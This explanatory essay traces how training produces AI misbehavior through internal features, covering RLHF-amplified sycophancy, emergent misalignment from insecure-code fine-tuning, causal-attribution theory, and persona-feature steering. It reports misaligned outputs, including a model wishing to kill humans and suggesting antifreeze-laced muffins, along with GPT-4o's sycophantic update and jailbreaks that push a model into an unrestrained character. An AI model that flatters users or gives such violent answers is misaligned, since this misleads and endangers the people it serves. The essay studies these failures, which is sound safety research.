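# Internal Mechanisms and Training Causes of AI Model Misbehavior

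## What is the difference between the mechanism behind a bad output and the training that put it there?

Large language models, the programs that generate text for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes misbehave. They may flatter the user, hide a flaw in a piece of code, or recommend violence in response to a harmless question. People who investigate these failures look for two kinds of cause. A *mediating feature* is an activation pattern inside the finished model through which a prompt leads to the bad output. A *training cause* is the data, reward signal or training procedure without which the model would not have acquired the behavior.

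Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between asking why a model did X on input Y and asking why the model developed this behavior. They grant that answering the first question is useful for purposes such as product assurance and legal compliance, but the answer holds for one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces. How much this broader scope matters depends on the goal, since someone who must quickly decide whether to keep a deployed model running needs to consider only one set of weights.

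### The stages of training

Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the prediction error. In symbols, θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Later stages use versions of the same step on different material, with a different definition of error.

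A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps the company used for GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generated responses to a prompt, reward signals rated them, and each update made higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI wanted the signals to reflect, among other things, whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users.

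The rating often originates with people, who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which raters prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the rewards are equal, raters are equally likely to pick either answer, and the wider the gap, the more likely they are to pick the one with the higher reward.

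### Weights, activations and features

After training, the weights stay fixed until somebody changes them. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the output, and it computes new ones for every token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers and adds its output to it. Each such list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

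A *feature* is a pattern in activation space that corresponds to a concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a pattern as a feature only if its activation predicts that the concept is present or expressed and it causally affects the output. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space and measure its strength by how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Single neurons seldom work as well, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

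A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that separates such overlapping features. It rebuilds each activation vector h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds the directions and z holds the amount of each. Its training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in z, so that only a few entries are nonzero at any moment. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is most active and label it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, built one with 2.1 million entries for GPT-4o. The labels need some caution because autoencoders that start from different random numbers can learn different features, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

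To find out whether a feature does anything, researchers intervene on it. *Steering* replaces h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α the strength and sign of the push. One common way to get v is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, average them again over prompts that it answers, and subtract; the difference is a direction for refusal. *Ablation* removes a feature's contribution altogether. For a direction v of length one, that means replacing h with h − (h·v)v and watching what changes in the output. (The same word covers leaving a component out of a training recipe.)

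A large steering effect is good evidence of causal influence but weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily produces the behavior. Barez and colleagues warn that steering along one direction may disturb several features at once, or produce the desired output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

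### One chain, from raters to a reply

Suppose a company trains an assistant using raters who slightly favor agreement, though nobody intended them to. When a user in the training data is mistaken, the raters choose the answer that agrees with the user over the one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. The reward model fitted to their choices scores agreement higher than correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

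Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. In the idealized case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. Suppose the assistant agreed with mistaken users in 30% of its replies before this training, and β is 5. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and the rate rises from 30% to about 76%. (This assumes that all agreeing answers earn one score and all correcting answers another, which is not true of real rewards.) Training has turned a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If the assistant had almost never agreed with mistaken users to begin with, agreement would still be uncommon after the same training.

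Months after a company finishes training an assistant and releases it, a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. The weights turn the message into activations, including a feature that tracks a user's wish to have a belief confirmed. Later layers use that feature to raise the probability of tokens such as "Yes". The program samples one and generates the rest of the reply from there.

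| Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|
| Raters choose between pairs of answers | Past event |
| Developers fit a reward model to the choices | Past event |
| Reinforcement learning updates the weights | Past event, repeated many times |
| The finished weights | Lasting state |
| A mistaken user writes a prompt | Happens anew each time |
| The agreement feature becomes active | Happens anew with each such prompt |
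| The assistant's reply agrees | Happens anew each time |

The agreement feature fits two of these categories. Its activation is temporary, but the weights that produce it whenever a suitable prompt arrives remain even when nobody is using the assistant.

Interventions on the training records, the weights and individual runs have different effects. If the company deleted every rater's file the day after release, no reply would change, because the raters' taste affects replies only through the weights. Editing the weights affects all later prompts, while steering affects only the runs in which somebody applies it and leaves the weights unchanged.

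The assistant is invented, but the early links have real counterparts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites work showing that preference models often favor agreement over correctness. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they considered. A bias can also affect a model through a small share of the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered the material for 5% of prompts in both a fine-tuning set and a preference set, which was enough to instill traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in an 8-billion-parameter model.

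Inspecting the mechanism behind a bad output does not always reveal how training produced it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a small model, Pythia 160M, whose performance on one task fell below chance partway through training and then recovered, while its overall prediction error kept falling. Inspecting only the final circuit would have missed a different arrangement that had been at work earlier. Barez and colleagues also report research in which the components that carry out a computation changed during training while the computation persisted.

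### The insecure-code experiment

In the invented case, the bad behavior resembles what the raters rewarded. The link between training and behavior can be much less obvious. The standard example is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully in a broad range of situations. Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported it in 2025.

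Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team assembled 6,000 examples, each pairing a coding request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with a reply that contained a security hole. No label or comment marked the code as insecure. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reproduce a typical example in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The user asks for a function that fetches alerts from a web address, and the code checks that the address belongs to the company by matching it against a pattern. A dot in the pattern is missing its backslash, so it matches any character, and an outsider could pass the check by registering evil-mycompany.com.

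The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on this set and then asked them questions that had nothing to do with code. When asked for its wish, one model said it wished to kill humans who were dangerous to it. A model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group; the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the higher figure comes from eight questions the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, while the lower one comes from 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the effect occurs on questions that weren't selected for striking results.

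The case for a training cause rests mainly on the control sets described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. Models fine-tuned on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Another, called *educational-insecure*, kept the insecure replies word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the original tests either, so the insecure code was not sufficient by itself; it mattered that the user had not asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for vulnerable code explains the reply without any malicious intent on the assistant's part. The later work by Dubiński and colleagues somewhat weakens the evidence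 from this second control, because GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a similar educational framing.

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it covers. The two results are compatible, since the open models in that paper are also very large, at 235 and 397 billion parameters. Other kinds of training can trigger the effect too. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In the reinforcement learning, the training signal was a score and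 contained no bad text to imitate.

The original comparisons identify something in the training that made the difference, but not what changed inside the model. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the team did not think it had a full explanation. Wang and colleagues looked inside and found features associated with misaligned characters, or personas.

### Three tasks for the word "cause"

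People who ask what caused a failure may want to explain one output, repair one model, or prevent the same failure in the next model. An answer that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

In the case of the antifreeze muffins, the fine-tuned model gave acceptable answers to most questions most of the time, though its training history was always the same. That history can explain why such a reply was possible, but not why the model gave it on this occasion rather than another. Explaining that requires looking at the prompt, the features active in that run, and the randomness in how the program samples tokens. The natural test of a feature's role is to change it in the same run and see whether the reply changes.

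Repair requires something that a developer can alter in the existing model, but it can succeed with very little understanding of what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Within days the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. Neither step required anyone to find a feature in the model or determine which part of the training was at fault. Developers do have to show that the behavior stays away across the range of prompts people will actually send. Biderman and colleagues describe a repair that they think fell short. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to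 users' prompts, which varied the pictures but left the bias in the model.

The next model will have different weights, so a steering vector from the old one may not work on it, but the raters, the reward signals and the training team's habits carry over. In its early assessment of the April update, OpenAI said it believed that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The direct way to test this explanation would be to train the model again without the suspected change and see whether the sycophancy still appears, but for a large model that takes far more compute than adding a vector to its activations.

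## Which cause in a chain deserves to be called the root cause?

The reply about the Great Wall depended on the raters' taste, the reward model, the training updates, the finished weights, the agreement feature and the user's message. If any one of them had been missing, the assistant might well have answered differently. People who speak of *the* root cause pick one item from such a list, and accident investigators have their own definitions for doing so. The choice depends on what somebody wants to explain or prevent, not on an item's place in the chain. Once they have decided on that goal, whether a particular change would achieve it is a matter of fact.

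### Picking one condition from many

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), argued that an effect almost always follows from several conditions together. A man eats a certain dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, but it would not have done so without his particular constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps the weather. For Mill the real cause is the whole set, and we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". (Epidemiologists use a similar idea when they speak of the component causes of a disease.)

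Mill also explained why people single out one condition as the cause. Eating is an event, and the effect begins as soon as the eating happens, whereas a person's constitution is a state that may have lasted for years. The event therefore seems closer to the effect, although both are equally necessary. People also choose a cause to suit their purpose. When a chairman's casting vote decides a motion, people who want to hold him responsible call him the cause of what follows, although his vote counted no more than any other vote in favor.

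The same tendency can affect accounts of model failures. The prompt arrives and a feature becomes active just before the bad reply, while the weights may not have changed for months. This timing makes the prompt and the feature easier to notice, but it isn't evidence that they matter more.

Mill thought people were capricious in choosing which of an event's many conditions to call its cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought the choice followed principles, which courts also use to decide who caused a harm. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) reconstructs their account. A cause must be something without which the effect would not have occurred, except where two causes would each have been enough. It must also be a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances, or it is a mere condition. When a house burns down, people name the arsonist and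 ignore the oxygen, but after a fire in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, they might well name the oxygen. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. A peasant blames a famine on the drought, while an international food agency, which compares countries, blames the government for failing to build up reserves.

A later act or a coincidence can break the causal connection between an earlier act and a harm. If one person throws a lit cigarette into the bracken and another deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the second person caused the forest fire. But an owner who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York remains a cause of its theft, because thieves commonly exploit such opportunities. By this reasoning, if a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger fine-tunes the model on harmful data, whether the company is a cause of what the model then does depends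 partly on how common that kind of misuse is.

When people discuss a model failure, they often pick out whatever was abnormal as the cause. Developers use reinforcement learning on most assistants, so an engineer investigating the sycophantic GPT-4o update would naturally suspect the new thumbs-up signal rather than reinforcement learning itself. A critic of the whole industry might agree with the engineer on every fact about what happened but say that the cause was training on human approval.

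Lipton doubts that abnormality matters this much, since the drought would still explain the famine if droughts came every year. He thinks it matters more whether a condition made the effect more likely. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. Without the earlier speeding, he would have reached the intersection at a different moment and missed the lorry. But the speeding did not raise the chance of an accident, and people would not call it a cause.

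Because language models sample their replies at random, a bad reply can depend on details that did not make it any more likely, such as the exact second the user sent the message. The same message sent a second later might have gotten a different reply. Someone testing a suspected cause of misbehavior therefore needs to compare how often the misbehavior occurs over many samples with and without that cause. One changed reply is weak evidence unless the random draws were the same both times.

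### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have a standard way of classifying causes by when they act. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his New Hampshire summer place started south on the night of August 25, and gave four answers. A cold air mass passed over the area that day. The days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to leave. Its genetic constitution made it respond to such signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stayed. And a bird that eats insects would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Mayr called the weather and the bird's physiological state *proximate* causes. He called the genetic constitution and the lack of winter food *ultimate* causes, because natural selection had built them into the species over thousands of generations. A complete understanding needs both, and Mayr thought biologists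 could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was giving proximate causes and the other ultimate ones.

He illustrated this with tadpoles. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered that even the youngest tadpole, which cannot live on land, will grow legs if fed thyroid gland. The feeding experiment helps explain how legs grow, but not why frogs have a mechanism for growing them. Steering experiments have the same limit. If adding a vector makes a model flatter its users, researchers learn something about how the flattery arises, but not why training produced a model in which that vector has this effect.

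Mayr's scheme fits language models awkwardly in one respect. He counted the warbler's genetic constitution as an ultimate cause, although it was present in the bird on the night it left. A model's weights are likewise a product of history that is present at every reply. This hardly mattered for the warbler, because nobody in 1961 could deliberately rewrite a bird's genes. Developers can change a model's weights whenever they like, so it is useful to distinguish the weights from the training that produced them.

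In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a trait: what mechanism produces it, what it contributes to survival, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved. For an assistant that agrees with mistaken users, the mechanism is the agreement feature and whatever it acts on. The nearest thing to survival value is the reward that agreement earned. Development is how this one model acquired the feature during training. Evolution involves what passes from one model to the next, such as reused data, old reward models and the training team's habits. A developer who retrains one model may leave all of these in place.

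*Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) agrees with Mayr that "how" and "why" need different answers. But it rejects the idea, which biologists often attach to his distinction, that the mechanisms at work in individual organisms play no part in explaining how a trait evolved. The peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred it, and their preference was evolving at the same time. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil then affects which earthworms survive. The paper calls this two-way influence *reciprocal causation*. It adds that Tinbergen's questions do not solve the problem, because their answers still depend on one another.

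In reinforcement learning, too, the model and its training affect each other. The model generates the answers that the reward signals rate, so its current tendencies limit what training can reinforce next. That is why the outcome for the invented assistant depended on how often it already agreed with users. If the agreement feature existed in the earlier model, it helped produce the rewarded answers, so it was part of the training history before it mediated anything in the finished model. An investigator who classifies every item as either "mechanism" or "history" would miss this loop.

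### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske's *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) draws a distinction that suits software better. A *triggering cause* is an event or condition that the effect regularly follows. A *structuring cause* is what makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

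For a language model, the prompt is the trigger, and training is the structuring cause because it produced the weights that turn this prompt into that reply. The mediating feature's activation is part of the process that the prompt sets off, while the connections that produce the activation are part of the structure that training created.

Whether someone needs the triggering cause or the structuring cause depends on what they are comparing. If they want to know why the model flattered this user today but not another user yesterday, they should look at the prompts. They need the structuring cause to explain why this model flatters when another model, given the same prompt, does not. When OpenAI changed the sycophantic GPT-4o's system prompt, it changed the trigger but not the structuring cause.

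### Causes as points of intervention

These distinctions sort causes into kinds, while the *interventionist* account of causation tests whether something is a cause at all. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, James Woodward says roughly that X causes Y if, over some range of background circumstances, a possible intervention that changed X would come with a regular change in Y. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Pounding an almond into paste changes its color, but it changes too much else to show what effect the color has.

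A feature and a dataset can both pass this test. Woodward adds that a cause must be a variable, something that could have taken another value, so anyone who makes a causal claim has to specify the alternative. "The insecure code caused the misalignment" is a fair description if the alternative is secure code. If the alternative is the educational set, which contained the same code, the code cannot have made the difference.

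He also requires that the effect not depend on how someone sets the new value. For example, a given gas temperature should have the same effect on the pressure, at least approximately, however the molecules are arranged. If researchers weaken an agreement feature by the same amount, once with a vector at an early layer and once with a vector at a later one, and the replies differ, then "the level of the agreement feature" is not yet a well-defined cause.

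Causes that pass the test can still differ in ways that matter for repair, and he has written about three of these differences. One is *stability*, which is how far a causal relation still holds when background conditions change. Schreiber and Goldstein's replications in open models suggest that training on insecure code is a less stable cause than it seemed from the first results with GPT-4o. A steering vector would be stable if it worked across topics and languages and in long conversations.

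A cause can be called *specific* because it has few effects besides the one of interest, or because fine adjustments to it produce fine adjustments in the effect. Pretraining data affects nearly everything a model does, so changing it is a clumsy way to correct a single fault. A feature that controlled only flattery would be a much better target for correcting flattery.

*Proportionality* means describing the cause with the right amount of detail. If a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet chip, "scarlet" is too narrow a description of the cause, because crimson would have worked as well. "Insecure code" is also too narrow a description of the cause of emergent misalignment, since Wang and colleagues also produced the misalignment with bad health advice. "Bad answers" is too broad, because the insecure code in the educational set did not cause misalignment on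 the original tests. "Harmful answers that nobody asked for" is closer to the right level of detail.

Which cause counts as the root cause can depend on which of these criteria is used. A feature may be the more specific cause while the training data is the more stable one, if the same data would produce the same fault in a new model with different internal features.

Steering also differs from training in that its effect ends when the steering stops. Training is an *irreversible* cause, meaning that reversing the cause, for instance by correcting the dataset, does not undo the effect. Undoing it takes some other change, such as further training or a return to earlier weights.

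### Once the weights are fixed

A finished model computes its reply from its weights and its input. Two training runs that happened to end in exactly the same weights would therefore give the same distribution of replies to every prompt, however different their data had been. Let T be the training history, W the finished weights, X everything else that goes into a run (the prompt, the system prompt, the software and the sampling settings) and Y the reply. Then

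P(Y | T, W, X) = P(Y | W, X).

In philosophers' terms, the weights *screen off* training from the reply. Training still causes the reply, but only through the weights, so once the weights are fixed, differences in training history have no further effect on it. Laland and colleagues describe the same pattern in Mayr's picture of evolution, where an organism's ancestry affects its traits only through its present genes and environment.

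Someone might argue that we can ignore a model's training history. If training affects replies only through the weights, some change to the weights can cancel any effect of training, so a repair can be complete even if nobody finds the bad data.

A single finished model can be repaired without addressing what caused the fault in training. Suppose a neighbor secretly saws halfway through the beams of a roof. If snow later brings the roof down, most people will blame the neighbor rather than the weak beams. But a builder who replaces the beams before it snows makes the roof safe, whatever the neighbor did. OpenAI made a similar repair when it returned to the previous GPT-4o. This replaced all the updated weights, so the changes that training had made to them could no longer affect the replies. Neither repair prevents the same cause from damaging another roof or another model.

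The argument gives no support, however, to the idea that a repair to one feature is enough. Two claims are easy to run together here:

- Some change to the weights would bring the misbehavior down to an acceptable rate on all the prompts that matter.
- Changing this one feature would do so.

The claim that some change to a model's weights would stop a bad behavior is close to trivial wherever an acceptable model of the same design exists, because developers could swap in that model's weights. The claim that changing one particular component would stop it is an empirical claim about a particular model, and it can be false even when the first claim is true. For example, if a lamp lights whenever either of two switches is on, and both are on, turning off only the first leaves the lamp lit, although turning off both would darken it. A model may likewise have more than one route to the same bad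 reply, and this possibility underlies Barez and colleagues' warning about refusal directions.

Screening off also requires the complete state of the system. Suppose a company uses the same raters' choices to train an assistant and a separate filter that checks the assistant's replies. The raters' bias then reaches users by two routes, and repairing the assistant closes only one of them. The weights must stay fixed too. If the company resumes training on the old preference data, that data affects the model again.

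Test scores cannot take the place of the weights in this argument. Temperature summarizes a gas well because further detail about the molecules makes almost no difference to the pressure, but a test score or a reading of one feature may not summarize billions of weights as well. Two models with the same score may behave differently on other prompts, and their training records are then useful for deciding what to test. An investigator who knew that a model had trained on the educational-insecure set would think to try questions with an educational framing, which is where Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that the original tests had missed.

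### How much of the effect passes through the feature?

Researchers can try to measure whether a feature carries most of training's effect on a model. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) treat developers' decisions, such as the choice of training data, as interventions. They write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if developers made choice a, and measure the effect of choosing a over a′ by the average difference, E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. Let 1 stand for bad training and 0 for clean training, and let Y be 1 if a judge scores an answer as misaligned and 0 if not. The average of Y is then the misalignment rate.

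To divide the effect into parts, let M(t) be the level of the feature after training t, and let Y(t, m) be the outcome after training t when researchers hold the feature at level m. The definitions are:

- Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Mediated effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect. Both contain the term E[Y(1, M(0))], the misalignment rate of the badly trained model when researchers hold the feature at the level it would have had after clean training.

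The following numbers are invented.

| Training | Level of the feature | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | As clean training left it | 1% |
| Bad | As bad training left it | 25% |
| Bad | Held at its level after clean training | 4% |

Bad training adds 24 percentage points to the misbehavior rate. The direct effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points and the mediated effect is 25 − 4 = 21 points, so the feature mediates 21/24, or 87.5%, of the added misbehavior.

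The three points of direct effect also have a mechanism, which lies in parts of the weights that do not act through this feature. If researchers could hold all the weights at their values after clean training, the rate would be 1% and the mediated share would be 100%, whatever the bad training had been. This is another case of screening off, because training affects the model's replies only through the weights. The share that passes through any one feature is not fixed in this way, so researchers have to measure it.

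The feature's share also depends on which model researchers start with. Suppose they take the cleanly trained model, raise the feature to the level it reaches after bad training, and see misalignment go from 1% to 11%. The feature by itself adds 10 points, or about 42% of the total increase. Bad training with the feature held down adds 3, and the other 11 appear only when bad training and the raised feature are combined. The 87.5% figure correctly predicts how much misalignment would disappear if somebody blocked the feature in the badly trained model, but it overstates what the feature can do on its own.

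All of this assumes that the two models differ only in the training under study, so they need the same starting weights and settings, and preferably several runs of each to average out chance. Records of past decisions seldom meet this condition. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a system that sends harder queries to a larger model, which can make the larger model look worse than it is. The direction that researchers call "the feature" must also correspond to the same concept in both models, or its level in the old model has no clear meaning in the new one.

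Researchers must set the feature's level themselves, because if they only compare answers where it happened to be high with answers where it was low, hostile prompts might be raising both the feature and the misbehavior. Holding the feature fixed must also change nothing else. If it makes some answers incoherent, and the judge does not count incoherent answers as misaligned, then part of the 21 points comes from damage to the model.

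When the two models generate text, their replies usually differ after a few words, so it is unclear what the feature's old level should be at, say, the fiftieth word. Researchers could run the cleanly trained model on the text so far and copy the feature's level from there, or they could use an average, but the two methods may give different shares.

The judge must also be reliable. Frauen and colleagues point out that if a judge favors long responses and no unbiased human labels are available, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but still biased. Even with a perfect judge, the 87.5% would apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test.

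Even if every assumption holds, the calculation cannot show that the training cause is gone. The 4% is the misalignment rate of a model that has been through the bad training (the 1 in Y(1, M(0))), and the rate returns to 25% when researchers stop holding the feature down. The 87.5% is the share of the training's effect that passes through the feature, or 21 of the 24 points. It does not divide the blame between the feature and the training, because the training is responsible for all 24 points and would be even if the share were 100%. The experiment also leaves the dataset unchanged, so a company that fine-tuned another copy of the original model on it should expect a misalignment rate of about 25% again.

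## How do researchers show that a feature produces the behavior?

Before researchers can calculate how much of an effect passes through a feature, they have to choose which feature to measure, and a sparse autoencoder for a large model has millions. They usually start by comparing a misaligned model with an aligned one and listing the features whose activity differs most. Then they steer with those features and see whether the behavior changes. The comparison only identifies candidates, so evidence that a feature causes the behavior has to come from steering.

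### Comparing two models

Wang and colleagues gave 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers to the original GPT-4o and to versions they had fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. They recorded the average activity of every feature in each model and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. Next they steered the original model with each of these features at one fixed strength. They then tested the 40 that produced the most misalignment at a finer series of strengths and narrowed them to ten.

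One difficulty with comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is that fine-tuning changes more than alignment. A model that has trained on bad medical advice has also had a lot of practice at talking about medicine. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, therefore fine-tuned each of their models twice, once on subtly harmful answers and once on good answers from the same field. If Z is a feature's activity averaged over all tokens and prompts, its *activation shift* is

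Δ = Z(misaligned model) − Z(benign model).

Anything that both kinds of training did to the feature drops out of the difference.

Even with this control, most of the top-ranked features had no evident connection to alignment. They responded to particular tokens, the format of the prompt or the structure of a conversation. A feature's rank also did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. The strongest feature in the experiment ranked between 87th and 120th, depending on the field, so a researcher who tested only the top 50 would have missed it.

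Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to get a better list by estimating each feature's effect before steering with it. Their method needs only the misaligned model. They took prompts that this model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and asked how much less likely a given answer would become if a feature fell to its average level. Let a be the activation vector at some token, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's direction, and g the slope of the loss with respect to a, where the loss is higher when the answer is less likely. Then the change in the loss is approximately

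−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. A feature scores highly only if it is both active and influential. The researchers computed this score for the bad answer and the good answer to the same prompt and subtracted one from the other. The formula assumes that this sensitivity stays about the same as the feature changes. That is often not quite true, but the formula avoids running the model again for each of two million features.

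Researchers applied the method to a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The top 100 features by this score included more that could steer models toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity did, and their average effect was larger. The score therefore seems better for choosing which features to test, but it is an approximation, so the results still need to be checked by steering.

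### Steering in both directions

In the steering test, researchers add the feature to an aligned model to see whether misbehavior appears, and subtract it from a misaligned model to see whether misbehavior goes away.

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction makes its text incoherent, and a judge may score some of that text as misaligned. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed at most 10% incoherent answers and used the strongest steering that stayed within that limit. Vetter and colleagues kept the same limit but reported whichever strength produced the most misalignment. Both methods measure something close to a feature's maximum effect rather than its effect at its ordinary level of activity.

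The feature that steered GPT-4o most strongly was the one Wang and colleagues call the *toxic persona*. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat records, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. When the researchers asked one steered model to design a religion, it proposed ritual sacrifice and control over others from childhood. Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the models trained on insecure code and bad advice.

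They also found that the change in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model they had trained from every aligned one. This is useful for monitoring, but a high reading does not mean that a model will misbehave on a given test. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject.

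Training on bad car-maintenance advice may make the toxic persona feature more active because the feature helps the model predict that advice. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the original model toward the toxic persona and measuring how well it then predicted each training set. Its prediction error fell on all the sets of bad advice and rose on nearly all the sets of good advice. Training reduces prediction error, and making the feature more active is one way to do that when the advice is bad. The feature also affects answers to unrelated questions, which would explain why the misbehavior spreads.

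They acknowledge that their search was easier than many real investigations would be. They already knew what the misbehavior was, a judge could spot it easily, and the two models differed only by a short bout of fine-tuning. Some of these advantages were unnecessary. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without any prompts chosen to elicit misalignment, the toxic persona still came 58th. But they needed the prompts to test whether steering with it had any effect.

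### Several features at once

The toxic persona explains only some of these models' misbehavior. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Six of the ten strongest features related to sarcasm, understatement or mockery. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

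One feature can also contribute to more than one kind of misbehavior. Besides the model trained on bad health data, Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature, which they call "provocative", came first on the lists for both models. It is active on angry political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It isn't a specific cause of either behavior by Woodward's standard, so turning it down to reduce undesirable validation would probably change other behaviors too.

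All these features become more active after bad training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most. Several of them track advice, explanation or the answers in question-and-answer text. The feature with the largest drop is most active where an assistant's reply begins, and restoring its activity brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. No other feature from this group realigned the models without making them less coherent.

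Many of the features that worked well as a remedy could do little harm when researchers weakened them in the original model. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it. This would make sense if a misaligned answer needs both an active villain feature and a weakened assistant feature. In the original model the villain feature is largely inactive, so weakening the assistant feature leaves the model without much character (another model described its answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical"). In the misaligned model, strengthening the assistant feature may be enough to outweigh the villain feature. Nobody has shown that the two interact this way, but the results do rule out the simpler explanation that bad training strengthens a single feature and a repair has to weaken that same feature.

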